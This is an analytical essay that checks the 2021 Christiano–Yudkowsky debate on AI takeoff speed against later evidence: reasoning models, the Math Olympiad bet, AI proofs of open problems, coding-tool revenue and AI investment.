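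On Christiano's reading, developers changed the training objective but not the architecture. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 and started from its trained parameters. Even descendants of GPT-3 already had some ability to reason step by step. When Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to simple arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 rose from 18 to 79 per cent.

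Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found further support for this reading. Models trained for reasoning beat their original versions when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original versions solved at least as many problems when each had hundreds of attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so training that raises the 2 per cent to 80 may be making an existing ability reliable.

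This also explains why the method started working when it did. *Will scaling work?*, an essay from late 2023, argued that reinforcement learning becomes much more practical once a model gets the right answer at least occasionally, and gave a success rate of one in 100 as an example. At that rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47 per cent chance of containing a success to reward, compared with 0.6 per cent at a rate of one in 10,000. Steady gains from scale can therefore bring a model to the point where a new kind of training suddenly works.

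Yudkowsky has a good case too. The tokens in a model's working are random actions that developers reinforce when they lead to success, which is close to the change Christiano tentatively rated as large. Christiano may have meant random choices hidden inside the network, but he did not specify. Yudkowsky also used "architecture" loosely. One of his examples of the kind of change he meant was the difference between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which was partly a difference in how DeepMind trained them.

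A remark Yudkowsky made to Ngo matches later developments even more closely. Ngo had pointed out that it was hard to make a neural network use more computation while it was running. Yudkowsky replied that designs with this problem were "liable to need better versions invented of them", plausibly before scaling to general intelligence became practical. Reasoning models are a better version in this sense, because they can work longer on harder problems.

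There is also evidence that reasoning training can add new abilities, not just bring out existing ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and found that it could solve some tasks the original model could not, however many attempts the original had. Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable probably depends on how long it continues.

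R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index. Judging by the two largest Llama 3.1 models, the same gain would take a network about 28 times larger, or about 7 times larger if the smallest and largest are compared instead. These estimates are rough, because each score has a margin of error of several points, but they suggest that the first round of reasoning training improved the models about as much as Christiano allowed that a good new idea might, and did not make them radically better at once.

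DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, about a twentieth of what it reported for training V3. Christiano expected such easy gains to be gone once a field became crowded. But he also expected rivals to catch up quickly, and R1 appeared just over four months after o1-preview.

Christiano's prediction was closer to what happened. He had named a change of objective as the likely exception to simple scaling, while Yudkowsky had named a change of architecture. In the models whose designs are public, the objective changed much more than the architecture. Leading laboratories keep many of their designs secret, so their latest models may contain a large innovation. But Yudkowsky was right that enlarging GPT-3 alone would not be the main route to much more capable systems.

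### Tools, agents and learning from experience

Developers next trained models to use tools. A model working as an agent can search the web, run programs, look at a screen and click on it, then use the results to choose its next action. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

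Tools make it harder to say what a missing piece would be. A network that multiplies badly can run a calculator, and one that forgets can keep notes in a file. The whole system may have abilities that the network lacks, and developers can add such tools one at a time, which fits Christiano's picture of gradual improvement. But Yudkowsky's core was supposed to let a mind learn new subjects for itself, and a calculator does not give a network that ability.

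Learning from experience is a more serious candidate for a piece that is still missing. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during a task has to fit into the text it can read or the notes it keeps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI models struggled to improve through repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released later, learned the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 well when it could keep its reasoning between moves. But learning a short game is much easier than learning a profession over several years.

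### How much was the transformer worth?

The two men also disagreed about how much individual innovations had contributed. In 2021, Christiano thought LSTMs, the main kind of language network before transformers, would lag transformers by only about a factor of three if researchers kept improving them. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converged at large scale. He was sceptical of the threefold figure, and of a similar claim that later mixture-of-experts designs were about as big an improvement as the transformer.

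In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes and compared the computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation at a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth at a higher level. If the trend continued up to the amount of computation developers typically used in 2017, the advantage would be 77-fold. For mixture of experts, the researchers used an estimate from earlier work of only a twofold advantage.

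These results favour Yudkowsky on the size of the innovation. Christiano had said it would count against his view if a new design improved performance as much as making the model ten times larger. Enlarging a model tenfold takes ten times the computation if the amount of training text stays the same, and about 100 times if the text grows in proportion. The 77-fold saving in computation falls between the two. But the largest transformer in the experiment had only 29 million parameters, so the 77-fold figure depends on extending the trend a long way. The comparison also used a plain LSTM without the later improvements that Christiano had in mind.

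The same work supports Christiano about the years that followed. Gundlach and colleagues compared an early transformer with a modern one that had several widely used improvements, and the modern version's advantage did not grow with scale. They estimated a total efficiency gain over LSTMs of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. That total is the product of 352-fold from switching to transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training text, and only about 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

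A very large innovation can therefore still have gradual effects. A researcher who tested transformers on small models in 2017 would have measured a useful but modest gain, which then grew as developers spent more on computation. Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar on 14 September 2021, when he said that world-ending technology might bring no big jump on existing tasks at first and then scale much faster on less popular ones. Christiano could reply that this would give people years of warning.

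The choice of baseline also affects how steady progress looks. Transformers seem to become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM as developers enlarge them, even if nobody invents anything, but most of that progress disappears when the baseline is an early transformer. A smooth graph of algorithmic efficiency can therefore reflect one large invention made years earlier.

### Did the trend break?

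Christiano had said that any big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and reasoning models changed that relation considerably. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from August 2025 with about 20 billion parameters, scored 137 on Epoch AI's index. That is 8 points more than the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released a year earlier and is 20 times its size. Not all of the difference came from reasoning, since Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had already beaten the same Llama model by 2 points in December 2024 without reasoning training.

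Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to the best ordinary models and the best reasoning models. The leading ordinary models gained about 6 points a year, while the leading reasoning models gained 14. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, or about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' rate. By 1 September 2026, the best score in the data was 162.5, compared with about 145 if the ordinary models' trend had continued, which put the field roughly 2.7 years ahead of that trend.

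This is much smaller than the lead of about ten years that Christiano estimated for AlphaGo Zero. But the index covers many abilities, and the break occurred in one of the most crowded fields in technology, so it is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The change in slope matters more than the initial jump, because the gap from the old trend grows for as long as the faster rate continues.

A smooth acceleration could explain much of the same evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best overall, but on each, some smoothly accelerating curves also did well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so either the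 date is imprecise or reasoning models were not the only cause.

One of the four measures comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people need for tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found growth 40 per cent faster from October 2024. Together these figures imply a doubling every five months, or about fivefold growth a year instead of threefold. Even the slower rate would have produced large changes within a few years, as Christiano expected.

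The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models unusual machine-learning problems and allows them five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A core of generality should also help with unfamiliar problems, so rapid progress only in subjects with checkable answers would be weak evidence that developers had found such a core.

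Researchers argued about apparent jumps before reasoning models existed. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from scoring that gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a problem takes ten steps, for example, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent raises its chance of getting all ten right from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent.

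Christiano had anticipated this in 2021. He said that results on hard problems would stay flat for a while and then rise, so forecasters should look at problems of varying difficulty. Doing so makes the jumps more predictable, but they still matter. A computer program with one serious mistake may be useless, so someone who needs the whole program to work does see a sudden improvement.

### The Turing test both men thought would come late

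Yudkowsky did not expect any AI to pass a demanding Turing test before the end of the world as people know it, and Christiano did not expect one to pass before world output had doubled within a four-year period. Neither the end of the world nor the doubling had happened by December 2026, so any machine that had passed the test by then would have proved them both wrong.

Christiano meant a test in which a judge who is about two standard deviations better than average at the task, roughly in the top 2 per cent, tries to tell the AI from a fairly smart human. The judge gets several rounds to learn what works, and everyone involved is seriously trying to win.

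The best-known recent test was much easier. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego (2025) had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. The judges, who were students and paid online volunteers, chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, they chose it only 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

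This is a pass on Jones and Bergen's terms, but it does not contradict the 2021 prediction. Five minutes is little time to probe for weaknesses, and the judges were not selected for skill. A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, due to be settled by 2029, uses a test closer to the one Christiano described. Under its rules, each of three judges spends two hours with the machine and two hours with each of three people.

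The demanding test is also a poorer guide to ability than it seemed in 2021. Developers usually train their models to say that they are AI, and a judge can recognize a model because its answers are too knowledgeable or arrive too quickly. Yudkowsky had made the converse point to Ngo, that people cannot generally pass as AIs and nobody can pass as a calculator by studying arithmetic. A model that proves new theorems might still fail to convince an expert judge that it is human, and that failure would be weak evidence that it lacks a core.

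## Mathematics: the Olympiad bet and the move to open problems

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one formal bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and Yudkowsky won. The result is well known but is limited evidence about takeoff, because the bet was only about how soon AI would reach a certain level. The next sixteen months are more informative, because AI moved from school competitions to the most famous open problems in mathematics.

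The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems and prove their answers. Graders give up to seven points per problem, so full marks are 42. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, which usually takes five complete solutions and sometimes only four.

### The terms

The bet grew out of comments on the published logs in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if AI succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Someone pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave this about an 8 per cent chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky then put his probability at 16 per cent or more. Christiano began below 4 per cent but raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, as he explained on the page of the prediction market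 *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

Christiano published his final numbers in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of them. Yudkowsky never raised his own figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16 per cent.

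Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If one forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened and the other gave *q*, the first gains log₂(*p*/*q*) bits on the second. A gold medal would therefore gain Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, and no gold would gain Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits. One bit doubles the odds in a forecaster's favour. An onlooker who began undecided would move to 67 per cent for Yudkowsky after a gold, or to 52 per cent for Christiano without one.

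Even by his own numbers, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits from the bet, so he would have needed about twenty such bets to expect a gain of one bit. One reader thought that doubling the odds was far too large an update, given how little time either man had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less.

He was also uneasy about having the unusual opinion. One reader told him that most people in deep learning would go higher than 16 per cent, and another said they had bet the prediction market down from 58 per cent to 40. A third posted an estimate of 30 per cent, based on a hunch, and beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits under the formula above.

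### Silver, gold and full marks

In July 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised programs in the Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. Epoch AI notes that four complete solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years. However, the programs took up to three days over a problem, so they would not have met the bet's time limit even with a gold score.

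A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35, just enough for gold. They used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. The prediction market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

In 2026, AI systems got full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points, and Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 students did as well, according to the official results. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a score of 42 for each. Because AI systems now reach the maximum score, the IMO can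 no longer measure how far AI is ahead of the best students.

### Did an AI solve the hardest problem?

Christiano had set a rule for choosing the hardest problem, because he didn't want to argue about it afterwards. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either case, problem 3 counted instead. He thought some kinds of algebra might be easy for machines even when they were very hard for people.

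The exception applied in 2024, when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule therefore selects problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which only five students managed. Even if the rule had always picked problem 6, Christiano's 4 per cent event would not have occurred, because the bet's time limit would have applied to that problem too. His exception still looks sensible, because AlphaProof solved problem 6 in much the way he had worried about. According to Epoch AI, it repeatedly applied the property given in the question, which amounted to a long, tedious analysis of cases.

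In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects it, and neither company's model solved it. The event happened in 2026, one contest after the four-year period ended. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it, so neither man gained any credit.

In 2022, a former IMO medallist who had since served on the jury of a harder contest warned Christiano that his two probabilities were too close together. He wrote that a program built for the IMO might, for example, score 35 on the 2015 paper while having no chance on the final combinatorics problem. The 2025 models scored 35 and missed that kind of problem, though they weren't built only for mathematics.

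### How much was new in 2025?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little new ability. The argument depends on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. An IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated five problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. The contest had almost no problems between those levels, the range where the leading systems' ability lay.

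Earlier systems had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof solved an algebra problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a language model had solved a problem rated 30 from a similar American contest. Epoch AI's analyst also read the new proofs and found that most followed the obvious route. On problem 1, where a student can see in one step that removing a line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, the models needed paragraphs of algebra. The improvement was in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

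The analyst is convincing about the difficulty of the problems, but he understates how surprising the result was. Shortly before the contest, he had given only a 5 per cent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or would show real creativity. Both models then solved problem 3, although it turned out to be easy for its position, which partly excuses the forecast. He had also given only a 60 per cent chance that a language model would solve three problems, and two of them solved five.

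### Why the bet tests speed more than suddenness

Yudkowsky wins the bet if AI reaches gold in 2025, whether it improved at Olympiad problems by the same amount every year or could do nothing until 2025 and then reached gold in a week. To tell which happened, one has to look at the years before and after. The best scores from 2024 to 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, an increase of one problem a year. That looks gradual, although a specialised system set the first score and general models set the others. Language models alone improved much faster. In March 2025, none did well at first on the American contest, but by July two had reached gold at the IMO.

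Christiano had said in advance that the bet had little to do with his main reasons for expecting gradual progress. There was almost no earlier trend to extend. Few people had invested in theorem-proving machines, which had little economic value, so a surprise would not contradict his claim about crowded fields.

Yet he also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he must have thought gold about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard than if it was not. His reason was that an early gold would suggest progress depends more on where people put their engineering effort than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". He was presumably picturing a dedicated project like AlphaProof, but the gold came from general language models trained to reason. Because these belong to the most crowded part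 of AI, his reason for updating is weaker, but it is also harder to explain the speed of progress by saying that too few people had worked on the problem before.

### From competition problems to open ones

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a student can find in an afternoon, but an open problem may have no reachable solution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, but adds that the Olympiad results did not necessarily mean AI would make important advances in research.

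The move to open problems started with obscure questions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. They are an uneven test, since some had simply attracted no attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because somebody noticed a solution that was years old. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI had helped to solve around 50 by late March 2026, a few with hardly any human involvement.

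More important problems followed within months. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described AI's work on the unit distance problem as a significant autonomous contribution. That problem, also from Erdős, is to find the largest possible number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that are exactly one unit apart. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research-level problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that on seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, described the same test as a victory for people.

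That reading was soon out of date. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a 30-year-old conjecture was announced to be false on 23 July, and a 153-year-old one on 30 July. Ten results from an early version of OpenAI's Astra followed on 1 August, and OpenAI said they had cost roughly $2,000 to find. All ten concerned problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. That month, a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI said AI had solved only 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, mostly the less interesting ones.

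On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, and this time the number of attempts was known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of all the problems it was given. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT's most expensive version, which would cost perhaps $100 to $1,000. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

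Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. A fast search through many cases can sometimes find a counterexample, but it usually can't produce a general proof. The model also used ideas from one area of mathematics in another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Tim Santens wrote there that he had considered another of the results "complete science fiction".

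A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed on 20 November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, and reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, solving 90 problems from a list of 500 would take about 29 years. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 problems on a list of the top 500. The comparison is rough because AI systems drew up that list, and it differs from the one AI Impacts used.

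### How long did it take to cross the human range?

This history is a better test of Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would cross the range of human ability faster and faster, and of Christiano's that the crossing would still take years. Both predictions can be true, and the two men disagree about how short the crossing will become.

In October 2021, while the two men were still arguing, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-3 solved 55 per cent of a sample of primary-school maths word problems. Children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent on the same problems.

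| Subject | Early competence | Beyond the best humans | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: a program beats a person in a tournament game | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion | 30 years |
| Go | 1968: a program beats a beginner | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 48 years |
| Mathematics from school level | October 2021: close to children aged 9 to 12 | Autumn 2026: hundreds of results on open problems | 5 years |
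| Research mathematics only | Early 2026: obscure Erdős problems | Autumn 2026: the same results | Under a year |

Mathematics took five years where the board games had taken decades, as Yudkowsky predicted, and five years is also the kind of period Christiano had in mind. The final stage was shorter in Go than in chess, but longer again in mathematics. Chess programs needed about nine years to get from beating a grandmaster in a tournament to beating the world champion, AlphaGo needed five months to get from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol, and language models took about fifteen months to get from Olympiad gold to the October results. However, the gap between a gifted student and the combined efforts of all mathematicians is much larger than the gap between two professional Go players.

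The last row of the table is the hardest for Christiano to explain, but how hard depends on when one dates the start of the crossing. By mid-2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had improved on known results in several research problems. Epoch AI regards this as a different kind of achievement, because AlphaEvolve searched for better numerical solutions that a program could score and did not write proofs. Counting it would lengthen the crossing to about a year and a half.

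"Beyond the best humans" also needs qualifying, because the October model failed on most of the problems it tried, and finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's work. Mathematicians also decide what is worth proving. But djbinder sees no precedent for these results in the history of science.

### A threshold or a steep slope?

The autumn of 2026 felt like a threshold to many mathematicians, partly because people had already solved nearly everything within their reach. The problems that remain start at about the limit of human ability, so an AI that improves steadily will solve almost none of them for years, then a great many in a short time.

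Suppose, for example, that the difficulty of 1,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and that an AI's ability starts three standard deviations below the average problem and rises by one every few months. The AI will have solved about 1 problem at the start, then 23, then 159, then 500, even though its ability rises by the same amount at each step.

A real threshold could produce the same totals, so the order in which the problems were solved is better evidence. If ability rises gradually, weaker systems should solve the easier open problems first, and they did: neglected Erdős questions by March 2026, some research-level test problems in June, questions that had been stuck for a decade by August, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Before that, the Olympiad scores had risen one problem at a time. At every stage, somebody had already built a somewhat worse system that could do somewhat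 less. If a core of general intelligence began working only when its last piece was in place, there should be a gap in this record, but no obvious gap appears.

Competing companies also stayed close to each other, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field. Two reached gold in the same week, several reached full marks a year later, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks after OpenAI's 372 results.

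Yudkowsky better predicted the economic effect of such results. He had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example, and Christiano had given a one-in-three chance that an automated proof of it would come before sustained growth of 7 per cent a year. Growth has come nowhere near that. If Alpöge's proof counts as automated, a forecaster who was sure of this order would score up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits better than Christiano, a larger difference than the Olympiad bet produced. The October results have had little economic effect either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually.

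Progress was also fast enough to remove most of the warning that Christiano's view predicts. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called an acceleration in mathematics "likely" but hard to benchmark. Less than two months later, OpenAI published the 372 results. Mathematicians did get a mediocre AI researcher before a great one, but the gap was months rather than years.

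## Coding assistants, AI spending and economic growth

Mathematics was a poor test of Christiano's central claim, which was about economic value, because proofs earn almost no money. He expected AI to earn more every year in many industries and to attract enormous investment. He also expected world output to grow much faster before the most powerful systems arrived. By late 2026 the income and investment had arrived, but world output was not growing much faster.

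### Codex and its successors

OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, a month before Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate on 14 September. Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly capable when it appeared. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but thought it was still not useful. In the debate, he guessed that income from Codex would quickly reach an initial level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

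Most people used Codex through GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft company, began charging for Copilot in June 2022. OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in 2023, so the fairest test is the income of coding products generally. The table compares three of them with a path that starts at $10 million in 2022 and doubles each year. The Copilot figures are minimums, calculated by multiplying Microsoft's count of paying subscribers by the lowest list price of $100 a year. The other figures are annualised, which means a recent month's income is multiplied by twelve.

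| Date | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Claude Code | Total | Christiano's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $130 million | about $1 million | not yet released | about $130 million | $40 million |
| January 2025 | $270 million | $100 million | not yet released | about $370 million | $80 million |
| February 2026 | $470 million | about $2 billion | over $2.5 billion | about $5 billion | $160 million |

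Cursor is a code editor from a start-up, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By early 2026 the three products earned about 30 times as much as Christiano's path implies. Their combined revenue doubled about every eight months during 2024 and about every three and a half months after that, so it did not follow a steady exponential either. Growth sped up as developers moved from tools that suggest a few lines of code to agents that carry out whole tasks.

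The two men had considered a bet that Christiano would win if income from Codex rose along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier". Yudkowsky did better on those terms. He had also said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated industry such as coding. But he gave no numbers, and his view allowed this result without predicting it, so he deserves little credit for it. The acceleration also took more than a year and involved several companies, which is much closer to Christiano's picture than to a prototype that suddenly transforms an industry.

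Income is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, as Yudkowsky warned. If a $2,400 subscription makes a programmer on $150,000 a year 10 per cent more productive, the employer gains $15,000 and the seller collects less than a sixth of that. Income can also overstate usefulness. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random half. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but some of the early income evidently came from people who were mistaken about the benefit.

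### Why first versions should matter little

Codex earned almost nothing at first, which is what Christiano expects of new technologies in general. Discussing the reasons with Christiano and Yudkowsky on 22 September, Cotra explained that the Wright brothers' first flight did not disrupt the travel industry because travel companies competed on measures such as cost per mile, and hardly anybody was trying to make machines fly higher.

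Bensinger replied that how bad a prototype is depends on the technology's physical properties, so studying GPT-3 closely would reveal more than thousands of examples of ships and buildings. Yudkowsky objected to treating AGI as the climax of a story about earlier AI. He thought AGI could be "just a Thing That Happens", much as the Wright Flyer did not need a new kind of steel to start something separate.

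The history of coding assistants fits Christiano's view closely, but Yudkowsky can accept all of it, since he regards such products as part of what happens before general intelligence arrives. Christiano offered a sharper test in the same log, saying that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever innovation that helped more than spending four times as much on computation. He conceded that the transformer had been an exception. By his reading of the original paper, it matched earlier translation programs with about a hundredth of the computation for English to German and about a tenth for English to French. He counted this as evidence against his view but did not expect further gains as large. Yudkowsky did, and he thought this disagreement was a promising one to test.

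Reasoning models are the best test so far, and the evidence from them counts against Christiano. DeepSeek's reasoning training took little computation but improved its model about as much as making the network at least 7 times larger, which would have taken at least 7 times the computation. Christiano could answer that OpenAI, which released the first such model, was already one of the largest laboratories in the field. His rule concerned discoveries that take little work compared with all earlier work on the problem.

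### One model, one project, the whole industry

On 21 September, to avoid influencing one another, Christiano and colleagues hid their predictions of AI spending until the others had written theirs. Christiano imagined Google investing $100 billion to train one model, with the whole industry spending far more. Yudkowsky wrote that he would begin to be surprised if AGI cost more than one of TSMC's chip factories, and guessed that Christiano's figure would be "$10 trillion dollars or something equally totally shocking".

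Christiano had not written $10 trillion. After reading the guess, he said that his estimate for the entire effort was in that region, counting research, chip manufacturing and data centres. He admitted that he had not offered a figure beforehand. The next day Yudkowsky spoke of $10 trillion "to train a model", which is a far more extreme event. The 2021 marks therefore apply to different things:

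| What the money pays for | Mark set in 2021 | Spending or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | $100 billion, which Christiano called slightly high | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest runs of 2025, by outside estimates |
| One AGI project | Above $50 billion, which Yudkowsky thought would weakly favour Christiano | Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners: $500 billion planned over four years |
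| One company | Hundreds of billions at Google for automating AI research, which Christiano gave as a sign of "crazy" times | Alphabet, Google's parent: $175–185 billion of capital spending planned for 2026, for all purposes |
| The whole effort | About $10 trillion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft: about $650 billion planned for 2026, and about $1.5 trillion in total since 2023 |

Stargate passes Yudkowsky's $50 billion mark if a data-centre programme counts as an AGI project. But much of its computing power will serve ordinary users, and no developer has disclosed spending close to $50 billion on a single model. Yudkowsky did not quantify "weakly". If he meant odds of 3 to 2, an undecided onlooker should become 60 per cent confident in Christiano's view. His odds of 20 to 1 for $10 trillion would raise that to 95 per cent.

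The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is nearly 60 per cent higher than their spending in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, their total since 2023 would pass the larger mark of $10 trillion in 2030. That total includes ordinary cloud computing and warehouses, but leaves out chip factories, start-ups and Chinese companies.

Christiano was also right about why people would invest. He said in September 2021 that no AI laboratory was close to covering its costs and that investors were putting in money in the hope of future success. Yudkowsky expected investment to grow rapidly mainly where AI could earn huge profits that regulators failed to prevent, as had happened with Bitcoin. But OpenAI's annualised income was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's was $14 billion in February 2026, together about 5 per cent of what the four large companies planned to spend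 in 2026. Christiano had described trillions of dollars of investment made largely in hope of future profit. Yudkowsky called that picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but investment on today's scale already makes it look much less strange.

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, earlier in this growth, tested both views. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discusses what should follow GPT-3, which Yudkowsky said had cost $12 million to train. He took the gradual view to predict that somebody would soon spend $120 million on a successor with about 30 times as much effective computation, counting better algorithms. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky would not have been terribly surprised if GPT-4 had done better on benchmarks without seeming much smarter in conversation. Shulman correctly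 expected people's impressions of the models to keep improving along with the benchmarks.

### Would the economy accept AI?

Yudkowsky expected AI to add little to economic growth until it was powerful enough to bypass governments altogether, because he thought law and bureaucracy blocked improvements that came from small amounts of cleverness. In his view, aircraft and medicines cost so much mainly because of regulation, and in many places it is illegal to build houses.

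Shulman answered by going through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and robotic factories were already legal. Warehouses were lightly regulated and belonged to an industry worth hundreds of billions. Restaurants, groceries and hotels came to about a trillion dollars, and finance to more than a trillion. Software was close to half a trillion, and how people write it was almost unregulated. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve more clients. He thought highly capable chatbots could more than double output.

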